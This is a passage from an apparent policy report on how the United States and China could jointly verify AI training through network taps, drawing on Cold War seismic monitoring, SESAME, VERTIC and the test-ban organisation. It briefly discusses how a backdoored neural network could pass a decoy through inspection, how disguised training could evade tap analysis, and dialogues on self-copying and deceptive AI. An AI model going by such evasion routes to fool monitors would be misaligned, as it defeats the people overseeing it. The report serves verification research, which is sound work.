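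IIASA still exists and has both American and Chinese members. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that its 19 member organisations provided only 27% of its €33.2 million income. Their contributions fell by 22% in a year, although China has decided to double its contribution from 2026. The institute rates disruption by outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk. This risk is real because the United States has recently been leaving such bodies. Science|Business' *US withdraws from multiple global research and technology organisations* lists several, including a Helsinki centre that the United States helped to found in 2017.

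### A shared X-ray source in Jordan

Rival states share expensive equipment at SESAME, a research centre northwest of Amman. It is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense light that researchers direct at their samples. According to the European synchrotron ESRF, its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Rungius (2020) describes in *SESAME* how UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, sponsored the centre's development. SESAME became an independent intergovernmental organisation in 2004.

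SESAME's members built it cheaply and slowly. Germany donated an old synchrotron, and *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory* (2026) notes that its parts now feed electrons into the main ring. Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey agreed to give $5 million each, according to the European Physical Society. Nuclear Engineering International put the total cost at about $90 million and reported that members' annual contributions cover the running costs. AsiaNews' *SESAME* says the project took 20 years to get started, but that the laboratory, which opened in 2017, has kept operating through wars involving its members.

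The members had a strong reason to share the donated synchrotron, since few of them could have afforded one alone. The United States and China can each easily afford a testbed, so they would share one only to gain confidence in the results. A neutral centre could still follow the synchrotron's example by starting with older servers that companies no longer need, and replacing them once the two sides had learned to work together.

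IIASA and SESAME deliberately avoided handling weapons secrets. In IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, Raiffa recalled Johnson's idea of working together on problems "other than military and space matters". Avoiding strategic subjects made agreement possible. It also reduced the danger from spies, because IIASA did no confidential research. Raiffa kept no confidential files and never locked his office. SESAME is open to all scientists from the region and beyond, according to the IAEA. No member would gain by secretly rigging its X-ray beam.

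In the tap project, each side might gain by rigging the equipment, and some rooms would need two locks. The precedents therefore support joint work on public models and published designs, but they are much weaker evidence that a neutral host could protect model weights or attack methods.

### Singapore

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists contributors rather than signatories. The contributors gave their own views and didn't commit their employers. They include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff from several AI safety institutes, but nobody from Nvidia or Huawei.

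The document lists "certain verification mechanisms" among the subjects on which competitors might gain by cooperating, but its glossary follows NIST in defining verification as showing that a system meets its specification. Its call for secure infrastructure that lets outsiders test models without stealing them is closer to the tap project. The conference is good evidence that Singapore can attract the right scientists from both countries, though chip engineers who know secrets would be harder to attract.

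Many American and Chinese AI companies are already in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asks whether the country can become Asia's neutral AI hub. Americans and Chinese can both make short visits without a visa. Milli Chronicle (2026), a minor news site, reports that skilled workers can get fast-track visas, but also that Beijing has restricted staff movements at some AI companies expanding abroad. Even if a host country admits Chinese engineers quickly, China could still stop them from leaving.

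Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States or China, but it has let American forces use its bases since 1990, which China would take into account. The United States would worry about chip smuggling. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. A centre would therefore need an inventory that both sides could inspect at any time. Singapore's national supercomputing centre has a few hundred Nvidia H100s, enough for early work on traffic analysis if other users gave up time on them. The project would have to buy separate machines for any tests meant to break them.

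### Switzerland and Geneva

Geneva has much more experience of hosting governments. American and Chinese officials held their first official meeting on AI there in May 2024, but a good venue couldn't make up for poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls the Biden administration's attempt at an AI dialogue "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

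The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, and its participants spoke at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026. David Edelman, an American participant, values the dialogue because governments can deny any connection with its results. This deniability helps people propose ideas for a specification, but it does not help at the acceptance stage, when both governments must formally endorse a device.

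Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and has a statute on privileges for international bodies. Full immunity goes mainly to organisations backed by governments, so a private foundation would get much less. Singapore has a similar law. In either country, the two governments would probably have to create the centre by treaty or formally sponsor it to protect its archives. This would give up some of the flexibility that let the United States stay in IIASA after its government withdrew.

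Swiss neutrality has also failed to guarantee trustworthy equipment in a very similar case. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments around the world, which trusted them partly because they were Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had rigged many of the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. China would be right to insist on taking apart any tap made in a Swiss factory, however much it trusted the Swiss government.

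Switzerland has far more computing power than Singapore's national centre. Its Alps supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, so researchers could use it to test how analysis software handles traffic on a realistic scale. But scientists from many fields share it, and its owners are unlikely to let rival states modify its racks. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes another Swiss initiative, ICAIN, which pools computing and data for work on subjects such as climate and health. ICAIN already cooperates with AI Singapore, but its purpose is to widen access to AI, and a verification project would need separate, guarded machines.

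American export rules would still apply to the chips in either country, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad might also apply if Chinese staff ran their own workloads at the centre. Both hosts have export controls too, so they might have to license each tap that an engineer took home to dismantle. The centre should seek a single licence from each government to cover importing, testing, dismantling and returning equipment.

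### Proposals without a building

No government appears to have offered a site for a neutral verification centre, although several people made related proposals in 2026. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) supports a global compact on extreme risks, with shared definitions and minimum safeguards. Greminger directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy but doesn't suggest a laboratory in Geneva. Edelman heard delegates in Geneva call for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, but doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong), published by Tsinghua, urges scientists in China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to work together on verifiable safety. Dong wants independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets, which is close to the purpose of the tap project.

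One reason for the lack of offers may be that a centre in a neutral country would be far from both rivals' AI industries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and computing are still mainly in the United States and China. Companies would send old machines and keep their best engineers at home. If IFP's estimate of about 50 technical specialists worldwide is roughly right, a centre with ten permanent researchers would need a fifth of them.

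IIASA also had difficulty recruiting staff. It partly overcame this by hiring researchers on fixed terms, so nobody had to move to Austria for good, and American funds topped up the salaries of some Americans. But the heads of other institutes were still reluctant to part with their best people, and a modern AI company would lose much more by lending an engineer for two years. Visits of two or three weeks are more realistic. They are long enough to write a specification or run a planned test, but too short for trying to break a device, which can take months.

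A neutral centre doesn't need the best hardware for every task. It could keep the spare taps under joint seal, along with the agreed design files and a trusted cluster. Neither side would then have to leave the reference copies in its rival's territory. Four servers for the trusted cluster and 40 taps would cost $1.6 million at the prices in the tap project's budget.

The centre would need to receive only hashes of the traffic and a small random sample of it. The 256 H100s in Cankaya's example send out about 8.3 terabytes a day. If a tap makes one 32-byte hash for each megabyte, the hashes total about 270 megabytes a day, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. The inspecting side could then ask for the traffic behind 1,000 randomly chosen hashes, about one gigabyte. The trusted cluster would check that this traffic matched the hashes and analyse it. Both governments would still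 have to approve the export of that gigabyte, and if China refused, the project would need a second trusted cluster there.

This reply works for storage and for analysing samples. It doesn't work for attack tests on current chips, because testing a sealed tap in Geneva can't show whether an identical one loses data on a new rack in Texas or Shenzhen. Sealed equipment also becomes outdated, so the two sides would have to select and seal taps again for every new model.

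### What a neutral centre could take on

A neutral centre could be more credible than any national laboratory, provided both states shared control of its money, staff and locks. Its security would be adequate for public models and sealed spares, but the centre would need years of practice before either state should trust it with valuable model weights. The main weakness of a neutral centre is its access to chips.

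A neutral centre would be best suited to work on the specification, which could be done in a series of short meetings without controlled hardware. IIASA could host these meetings if its council accepted the subject. Geneva would suit them if officials attended, and Singapore might be easier for company engineers. The centre could also run the random draw to choose which taps to install and which to dismantle, and host early attack tests on older machines. Manufacturing and the final tests on current chips would have to take place elsewhere.

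Like a host in the United States, a neutral centre would need a rule that both sides lock the equipment away if either loses access or leaves. The founders should also agree on how long the equipment stays locked away, perhaps two years, and pay for that period in advance, because a government that has just withdrawn is unlikely to keep paying the guards.

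## University consortia and independent verification groups

Two governments must agree before a neutral centre can open, and either can later stop paying for it. Private scientists can start with only a foundation's money, a licence for their equipment and permission to travel. They can publish without a ministry's approval, and a government that dislikes their work can say it was not involved.

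In 1986, two years before the Joint Verification Experiment, private American scientists used these advantages to set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site, without any agreement between the two governments.

### Forty-eight days from proposal to station

Thomas Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. While trying to count secret American nuclear tests, he realised that seismometers outside the Nevada Test Site could detect them. He told Hughes (2026), in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, that nobody would have paid for these seismic stations, because monitoring only the United States would have looked like taking the Soviet side. A colleague suggested monitoring both countries. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1985, and the Reagan administration had replied that nobody could verify the halt.

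Cochran approached the governments first. In January 1986 he showed a Soviet diplomat identical draft letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. The diplomat insisted that the letters also ask the United States to stop testing, which ended that plan. Cochran had more success with scientists. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel held talks with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who agreed to hold a workshop on verification in Moscow. Cochran made his proposal there on 22 May, according to *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). Within a week, Velikhov signed an agreement for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired NRDC's board, signed for NRDC. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan on 9 July, 48 days after the proposal.

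NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks (roughly $3 million in today's money). The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego lent most of the first instruments, and the US government granted an export licence in just over a week. The licence would be the hardest part for a tap project to repeat, because export controls on AI chips are much stricter than those on seismometers.

Both governments knew about the project. Cochran and DeWind had briefed the State Department before they left, and its deputy secretary, John Whitehead, sent a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. The Soviet side was nominally private, but the Academy was a state body. The Communist Party's leadership formally approved the work on the day the first station opened. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) put Velikhov in charge and assigned the party's propaganda department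 to arrange coverage in *Pravda* and on television. In *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall that the project faced strong opposition in the Politburo, which the Americans partly overcame by arriving so quickly.

A Chinese university would need similar backing from somebody senior. An unofficial tap project would therefore give Washington more deniability than Beijing.

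### What the scientists measured

By the end of August 1986 the two teams had three stations, all within about 200 kilometres of the test site. Pairs of American seismologists took turns working there with Soviet colleagues. They later lowered more sensitive instruments into boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep to reduce noise from the surface.

They began by measuring the background noise, because it determines the smallest explosion a station can detect. They also recorded American tests in Nevada, which could help test the American accusations about Soviet yields without recording any Soviet explosions. Seismic waves lose the same share of their strength in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan. The US government knew the yields of its own tests, so recordings of them in Kazakhstan showed how much the waves weakened on the way. Seismologists could then correct for that loss when they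 estimated Soviet yields from stations in Nevada. Cochran said in 1987 that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

In early September 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. The scientists wanted to know whether a state could hide a small nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern, which muffles the seismic waves. They chose charges that should produce about the same signal as a muffled one-kiloton nuclear explosion, assuming that a cavern weakens the signal by a factor of 50 to 100. All three stations picked up strong signals. Waves from an earthquake near New Zealand reached the instruments about a minute before one of the explosions, but the scientists could easily tell the two apart by the explosion's higher frequencies.

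Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) quotes Charles Archambeau, who was responsible for the project's seismic research, as saying that stations could detect a muffled one-kiloton test over more than 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area of a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres. He was extrapolating, because his stations were all within about 200 kilometres of the explosions. The partners had already agreed, in June 1987, to set up five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the site, which would test his claim better.

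The scientists could publish all this. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues (ten Americans and six Soviets in all), describes the first stations.

### What each government restricted

When the Americans reached Moscow in July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials told them they couldn't go to the test site. Cochran and Velikhov got permission for the stations by signing a memorandum that said recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. A few days before each test, a military officer flew to every station and sealed the instruments so they couldn't record it. It took so long to get the American team back afterwards that the stations were switched off about half the time over the next two months.

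Cochran thought the interruptions did little scientific harm, because the aim was to detect secret tests and Moscow was now telling him about its tests in advance. This is a fair defence of the research, but a treaty couldn't allow such interruptions, because a state could cheat by testing while the stations were off. AI companies might well ask a tap project for a similar right to disconnect the taps during valuable training runs. Researchers could accept this in early experiments, but they would have to end this right before either state relied on the taps.

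The American restrictions did more damage. In September 1986 NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose sites for three stations around the Nevada Test Site. The Reagan administration said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the method it preferred. Moscow refused, so the visitors could stay only seven days and had to choose the sites while in California, using maps, slides and rock samples. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that they were also kept away because they didn't represent the Soviet government. Being unofficial had helped the Americans get into Kazakhstan, but it gave Washington an excuse to exclude their Soviet partners.

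A team from the University of Nevada installed temporary instruments at the three sites without the Soviet seismologists. Velikhov and a Soviet delegation eventually visited Nevada, but the seismologists still had no visas in November 1987. A tap project should therefore wait to ship equipment in either direction until both teams have visas for the whole period of work.

### Whether the stations moved the official talks

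Within weeks, on 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey showed the House the first recording from Kazakhstan. The House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet halt continued, but the measure never became law. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to negotiate in stages, starting with better verification of the existing treaties, with the ultimate aim of ending all testing. Physics Today said the project might have contributed to this agreement.

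In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), Amramina and Pilipenko go further and credit the project with ending the deadlock. They work at the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, which provided the Soviet half of the team. Most of the other accounts also come from participants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* dated the progress mainly from the December 1987 summit, where the leaders agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment.

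In July 1987 members of Congress proposed building on the project by having the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. According to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow seemed willing, but the White House refused, even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. The project's stations therefore probably didn't change the administration's mind, though they made it harder to claim that Moscow would never allow them.

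The project's clearest effect was an increase in the number of stations. In April 1988 IRIS, a consortium of American universities, began a larger programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy that was to include about 20 stations on former Soviet territory. A consortium suited this work better than NRDC because it wasn't campaigning for a test ban. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one scientist on the 1986 team distanced himself from NRDC's politics and suspected that Moscow had motives beyond science, but still expected the experiments to be valuable. Engineers who disagree about whether AI needs a treaty could likewise work together on a tap.

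### VERTIC

Independent groups can also help without running experiments. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) is a charity founded in 1986 that helps to make, implement and verify international agreements. Its *Trustees' report* (2024) gives an address in east London. NGO Explorer's *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)* lists its latest annual income as £1,726,539. If each employee costs £85,000 a year, including overheads, that income would pay for about 20 people. Governments and foundations have both funded VERTIC, so it should disclose who is paying whenever it reports on a government's project.

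Most of VERTIC's work is analysis and legal help. Its researchers study how well verification methods work and what treaties require. Its lawyers help states write the domestic laws that a treaty calls for, such as a criminal ban on making chemical weapons. In the UK-Norway Initiative, VERTIC was an independent observer while government scientists built and tested the information barrier. It could describe how the two sides worked together, but it had no laboratory to check the electronics for a hidden switch.

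An AI group modelled on VERTIC could write a model law that requires data centres to admit inspectors and protects staff who report violations. It could also observe the random selection of taps, keep a public record of who had custody of each one, and explain the results to countries without their own chip engineers. None of this requires access to secret technology. The group would need American and Chinese staff from the start, since a London charity can't expect Beijing to accept it as neutral just because it is private.

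The $15.1 million of hardware in the tap project's budget equals between six and seven years of VERTIC's entire income, at $1.30 to the pound. An AI counterpart to VERTIC would do better to hire lawyers and observers and leave the hardware to a university.

### A shared theory and separate laboratories

Rivals can also share a theory in published papers and then develop it separately. In April 2025, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a method that uses AI to tell real nuclear warheads from decoys. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, the method builds on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists proposed together more than ten years earlier. The newspaper doesn't name those scientists, so the joint origin is uncertain. But specialists from the two countries were discussing the subject in 2015, when Marleau gave them a talk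 in Beijing about authenticating protocols of this type.

Under the "zero-knowledge" protocol, the inspected side proves that an object can sustain a nuclear chain reaction without revealing anything else about it. The Chinese team simulated millions of components, some made of weapons-grade uranium and others of less enriched uranium or disguised with lead, and trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart by their neutron patterns. During an inspection, a polythene wall with 400 holes between the object and the detectors scrambles the neutrons, so the network never receives a clear picture of the warhead's shape.

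The inspectors repeat the test several times with random changes. If a decoy had an even chance of passing each round, and the rounds were independent, its chance of passing ten would be 1 in 1,024. But a backdoor that made the network accept a certain decoy would let that decoy pass every round.

To prevent this, the two sides would write, train and check the network together and then seal it. The Chinese researchers criticise information barriers for being so complex that each side has to trust the other not to have hidden a backdoor. That criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to their own method, because engineers can't read a trained network line by line the way they can read a short program like the one in the British-Norwegian instrument.

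The researchers also withheld the warhead data because it is classified, so American physicists can test the idea only on their own objects. Even so, this is a very cheap way to cooperate. A Chinese group could publish software that recognises AI training from network traffic, and an American group could try to fool it on its own servers and publish the result, without anyone needing a visa. The two groups would learn a lot about the software but nothing about whether either government had tampered with an actual network tap.

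### Joint statements and joint experiments on AI

The longest-running unofficial channel on AI is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019. The two sides have published project reports and three reports on terminology. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize-winning student essay, says that two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue. The essay describes the joint glossary, which gives parallel American and Chinese definitions, as the dialogue's most tangible result.

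Definitions would be useful in the tap project's specification. For example, a rule might allow a cluster to run finished models but forbid training, and engineers on the two sides may disagree about whether small adjustments to a finished model count as training. If nobody notices the disagreement until the taps are built, one side's tap will report a violation that the other's doesn't.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together well-known scientists rather than policy specialists. According to China Focus, the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, has convened five sessions since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. Participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, including AI that copies itself without human approval. They called for international funds to support research on AI safety and verification in Venice later that year. The Shanghai session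 of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

China Focus overstates these activities when it describes them as jointly producing technical knowledge, since its main examples are glossaries, statements and meetings. Scientists can sign a statement against self-copying AI without agreeing on how to detect it, but to run an experiment together they have to fix the method in advance and accept a result that may embarrass one of them, as the seismologists did when they recorded explosions of known size. Neither channel is known to have run an experiment on verification equipment.

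MIRI, FAR.AI and other non-profits work on AI verification, as do Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, the companies that have Nvidia servers. No public account describes any of them testing a device with a Chinese laboratory. The specialists with hardware and the people with Chinese contacts are mostly in separate organisations, and a donor could bring them together fairly cheaply.

Official talks may not fill the gap soon. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the new intergovernmental dialogue exchange good practices and avoid anything like arms control until the two sides trust each other more. Dong thinks this is the wrong order, since Cold War rivals used seismometers and satellites precisely because they didn't trust each other. Dong wants AI verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Private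 engineers could begin under either approach, because their work doesn't commit either government to a limit.

### Donors, secrets and chips

Private groups can be credible to both states if they publish their data and let others repeat the work, but they depend on donors. A foundation that supports AI safety probably hopes that verification will work, so a laboratory that depends on the foundation for its next grant has a reason to describe a serious flaw as a problem for further research. Donors can reduce this pressure by paying for the whole project in advance and giving up any say over publication. Having donors from both countries would also help.

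Chinese partners have less freedom to disagree with their government. Since 2017 China has also required most foreign charities to register with the police or work through a Chinese partner that files the paperwork. Exchanges between universities come under separate and usually easier rules, so a university should sign the agreement even if a charity provides the money.

Universities are poorly suited to protecting secrets because they have open buildings and many foreign students, and American ones depend on the legal exclusion for research that they intend to publish. Still, an unofficial team can sometimes get close to secret information. In July 1989 NRDC and the Soviet Academy recorded the gamma-ray spectrum of a real nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Such a spectrum is the kind of data that an information barrier hides. Gorbachev's government wanted to show openness,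 so it allowed the measurement over the objections of Yuli Khariton, the scientist who had led the Soviet bomb programme. AI companies have no comparable reason to expose their model weights to a university.

Access to technology is also uneven. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. A university can buy a few ordinary servers and break them, but it can't force a chip maker to explain a private protocol. University experiments will therefore have to use public models, published designs and hardware that is legally on sale in both countries.

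### An experiment for two universities

A useful experiment is still possible within these limits. An American and a Chinese university could each connect taps of the same published design to two eight-chip servers. The four servers would cost $1.2 million at the prices in the tap project's budget, and ten taps would cost another $100,000. Employing four researchers for 18 months at $150,000 a year each would bring the total to $2.2 million, which is less than NRDC raised in 1986, adjusted for inflation.

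Each university would divide 200 hours of computing into one-hour slots. A random draw would decide whether each slot contained permitted work or forbidden training disguised as permitted work. Before starting, the university would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule. Afterward, it would send the tap's recordings to its partner, which would have to identify the slots that contained training. A partner that guessed would get about half the slots right and would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more right, so a score of 60% would show that the recordings helped distinguish training from permitted work.

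A score of 60% would still be far too low for a treaty, but the researchers could find out which disguises worked and publish them with the improved software. They would then swap roles and repeat the experiment. Because the host university controls its own servers and tap, the partner can't be sure that the recordings are genuine. The experiment therefore tests only the analysis, so the engineers would have to study tampering separately by exchanging taps and taking them apart.

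In the larger tap project, universities could write a first draft of the specification, publish an open design, develop the analysis software and run the early attack tests. Some could also photograph the layers of sample chips to look for alterations. Universities couldn't run the final tests on a company's secret traffic or accept a tap on a government's behalf. An independent group could watch the final tests and report publicly whether both sides followed the agreed procedure.

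If the early work succeeds, a larger version will need funding. After a few years, the US Air Force took over funding the Scripps team that had run the stations in Kazakhstan, and NRDC dropped out. Chinese engineers would probably leave a tap project if the Pentagon took over funding the American half. The two universities should therefore agree at the start that neither will accept military money for the joint work without the other's consent.

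## A treaty organisation on the model of the nuclear test ban

In July 1986, government experts in Geneva finished a report on a worldwide trial of seismic monitoring. That same month, private American scientists opened their first station in Kazakhstan. The private team had needed 48 days to get started, while the experts had been working for ten years. But governments had appointed the experts and paid for many of their stations, and the network the experts designed now monitors the whole planet for nuclear tests.

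Proposals to copy this system for AI often treat two bodies as one, but only the first, the Group of Scientific Experts, existed mainly to do joint verification research. It did this research and ran trials from 1976 to 1996, before there was a treaty. The second, the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), began in November 1996, two months after the treaty opened for signature, and builds and runs the monitoring network.

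### A group with a mandate but no treaty

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the Group to Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment. After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, they decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete and that seismologists needed a continuing group with a clear mandate from governments. Three years later, the negotiating forum now called the Conference on Disarmament set up the Group. The Group's members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, and Chinese experts were attending by 1986.

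Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, gives much of the credit for its success to its official mandate, which made it easier for states to send experts and invest in stations (*How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, 2013). The experts met for only four weeks a year, while hundreds of people at home built equipment and analysed data. The Group also chose its own leaders and had two chairmen in 20 years, whereas most international bodies rotate the job. Dahlman is judging his own work, but the treaty's seismic network follows the basic design the Group presented in 1978, which is good evidence for his view.

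In that design, stations routinely sent out a brief summary of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and supplied the full recording only when a data centre requested it. The tap design that sends out hashes and a small random sample of the traffic follows the same principle.

The Group adopted its reports by consensus, so any member could block a sentence it disliked. To make this rule less restrictive, it put each country's own findings in appendices that didn't need everyone's agreement. American and Chinese engineers could do the same with measurements they disagreed about.

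### Three worldwide tests

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 42 days of data, April to June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Participants | 75 stations in 37 countries | 60 stations in 34 countries | 133 stations; 60 countries took part |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |
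| Data | Brief summaries of signals | Summaries and recordings of signals | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request |

The first test used the World Meteorological Organization's network for weather data. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) lists many practical faults. Some countries entered their messages by hand or on punched tape, some telex lines were too slow for the incoming traffic, and all three data centres had trouble with wrongly coded messages, though most readings went out within a day. These problems persisted even though the Group had already held two smaller trials, in 1980 and 1981. A first international trial of taps would probably have similar problems with unsynchronised clocks or software that labels the same traffic differently.

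A political disagreement arose while the Group was writing up the results. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) records that some delegations considered the work "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others thought such matters were outside the Group's scientific responsibilities. In 1987 the Group nevertheless agreed to hold a second test, although multilateral negotiations on the treaty were years away.

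The second test produced over 80,000 signal recordings. According to a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), fewer than 2% of the messages had format errors, but about 20% of the readings arrived late. The data centres could match fewer than half of the readings to an event, partly because many stations reported small local tremors.

The centres also disagreed, although they worked from largely the same data. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' reports, and about 60% appeared in at least three. If every centre had the same chance of catching any event and their misses were independent, the 40% figure would mean that each caught about 80% of the events (0.8⁴ is about 0.41), and about 82% of events would have appeared in at least three reports. The real figure was about 60%, so some events must have been easy for every centre to catch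 and others hard. Analysts of tap recordings in Washington and Beijing would probably also agree on the obvious cases and disagree on the disguised ones, which are the ones that matter for catching a cheat.

For the third test, the Group replaced the four centres with one in Arlington, Virginia. Ringdal (1996) reports in *Monitoring a CTBT* that 45 countries were supplying data after a year, but that recruiting them had been harder and slower than expected. Some joined only with money or technical help from other participants. Foreign scientists helped to develop and run the centre, which might otherwise have looked like an American national laboratory. The Group also had the system evaluated by experts who understood it well but didn't operate it.

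The Arlington centre listed 99,212 events in its bulletins before it closed. Its software then went to the Commission in Vienna, and many of the Group's members continued there as staff or national delegates. But 20 years after the Group began, Ringdal noted that methods for authenticating the data still needed development and testing. A tap project couldn't leave authentication that late, because neither side would have another way to confirm most of the readings.

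### How the Preparatory Commission works

All 187 states that have signed the treaty belong to the Commission. They try to decide by consensus, though the rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance. They pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, adjusted for the difference in membership. The American share on that scale is about 22% and the Chinese share about 20%, or roughly $31 million and $28 million of the 2025 budget of $139.3 million. If either country refused to pay, the Commission would lose about a fifth of its income. The members have frozen the budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027, so inflation will reduce what it can buy.

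The budget comes from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), which also lists 340 staff from 92 countries. The Commission has cost about $3.1 billion since 1997. The tap project's $15.1 million of hardware would take about 40 days of the Commission's budget. Staffing would be a bigger problem for an AI version, since the Commission employs 227 professionals and IFP could count barely 50 technical specialists in AI verification worldwide.

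The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases. According to its annual report for 2025, the Commission had certified 293 stations as meeting all its technical requirements by the end of that year. They included a Chinese station certified in 2025. Another eight stations were installed but not yet certified.

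National institutions usually operate the stations. For example, NORSAR (2025), a Norwegian seismological institute, runs the six in Norway. The host country pays to maintain its auxiliary seismic stations, while the Commission pays for authenticating their data and sending them to Vienna. Under an AI agreement, a company could similarly run its own data centre while an outside body maintains the equipment that authenticates the tap's records.

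Every member can receive the stations' data and the Commission's analysis. The Commission distributes about 14 terabytes a year. Governments decide for themselves whether an event was a forbidden explosion. The United States has donated some of the analysis software, and experts from 25 national data centres are testing its latest version. This is a useful precedent for a tap project because other countries' experts work with the American software themselves instead of relying on an American report about it.

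Inspectors may not visit the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force, so for now the Commission can only practise inspections. It held its last full-scale field exercise in 2014 and chose Namibia to host the next one in 2026.

### Members that have not ratified

Inspections cannot begin until 44 named states have ratified the treaty, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China signed it on 24 September 1996 but have never ratified it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification on 8 November 2023, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. All three remain signatories and therefore members of the Commission.

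The ban is under strain. Morning Star's *Nuclear test ban treaty head issues warning to US and Russia* (2026) reports that both countries threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the Commission's secretariat, warned that other states would follow any country that tested. AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* reports that he also said China, Russia and the United States needed to find a way to ratify the treaty.

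Rival states can evidently support a monitoring system for decades without binding themselves to the rule it monitors. This is encouraging for joint research, which doesn't need a treaty either. But it gives less reason to hope that the research will lead to an agreement, because even an excellent monitoring system has not been enough to get these three governments to bring the treaty into force.

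### Signals that cross borders and signals that don't

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that no government can stop at its border. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a large group of seismometers in Norway recorded every American and Soviet test that researchers later checked against the two countries' own records.

A data centre reveals much less from a distance than a nuclear test does, because the traffic between its chips stays in cables inside the building. Two data centres that each draw 100 megawatts look much the same from orbit, even if one is training a forbidden model and the other is answering customers' questions. Telling them apart reliably requires an instrument on the premises.

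Seismic stations can also check one another, because stations in many countries record the same explosion. Seismic waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second just below the Earth's crust. If a government secretly set its station's clock wrong by ten seconds, its reading would put the explosion about 80 kilometres too near or too far away, and the other stations' readings would expose the error. Taps lack this protection because the inspecting side could put one at each end of a cable and compare both with a power meter, but all three instruments would be in a building that its rival controls.

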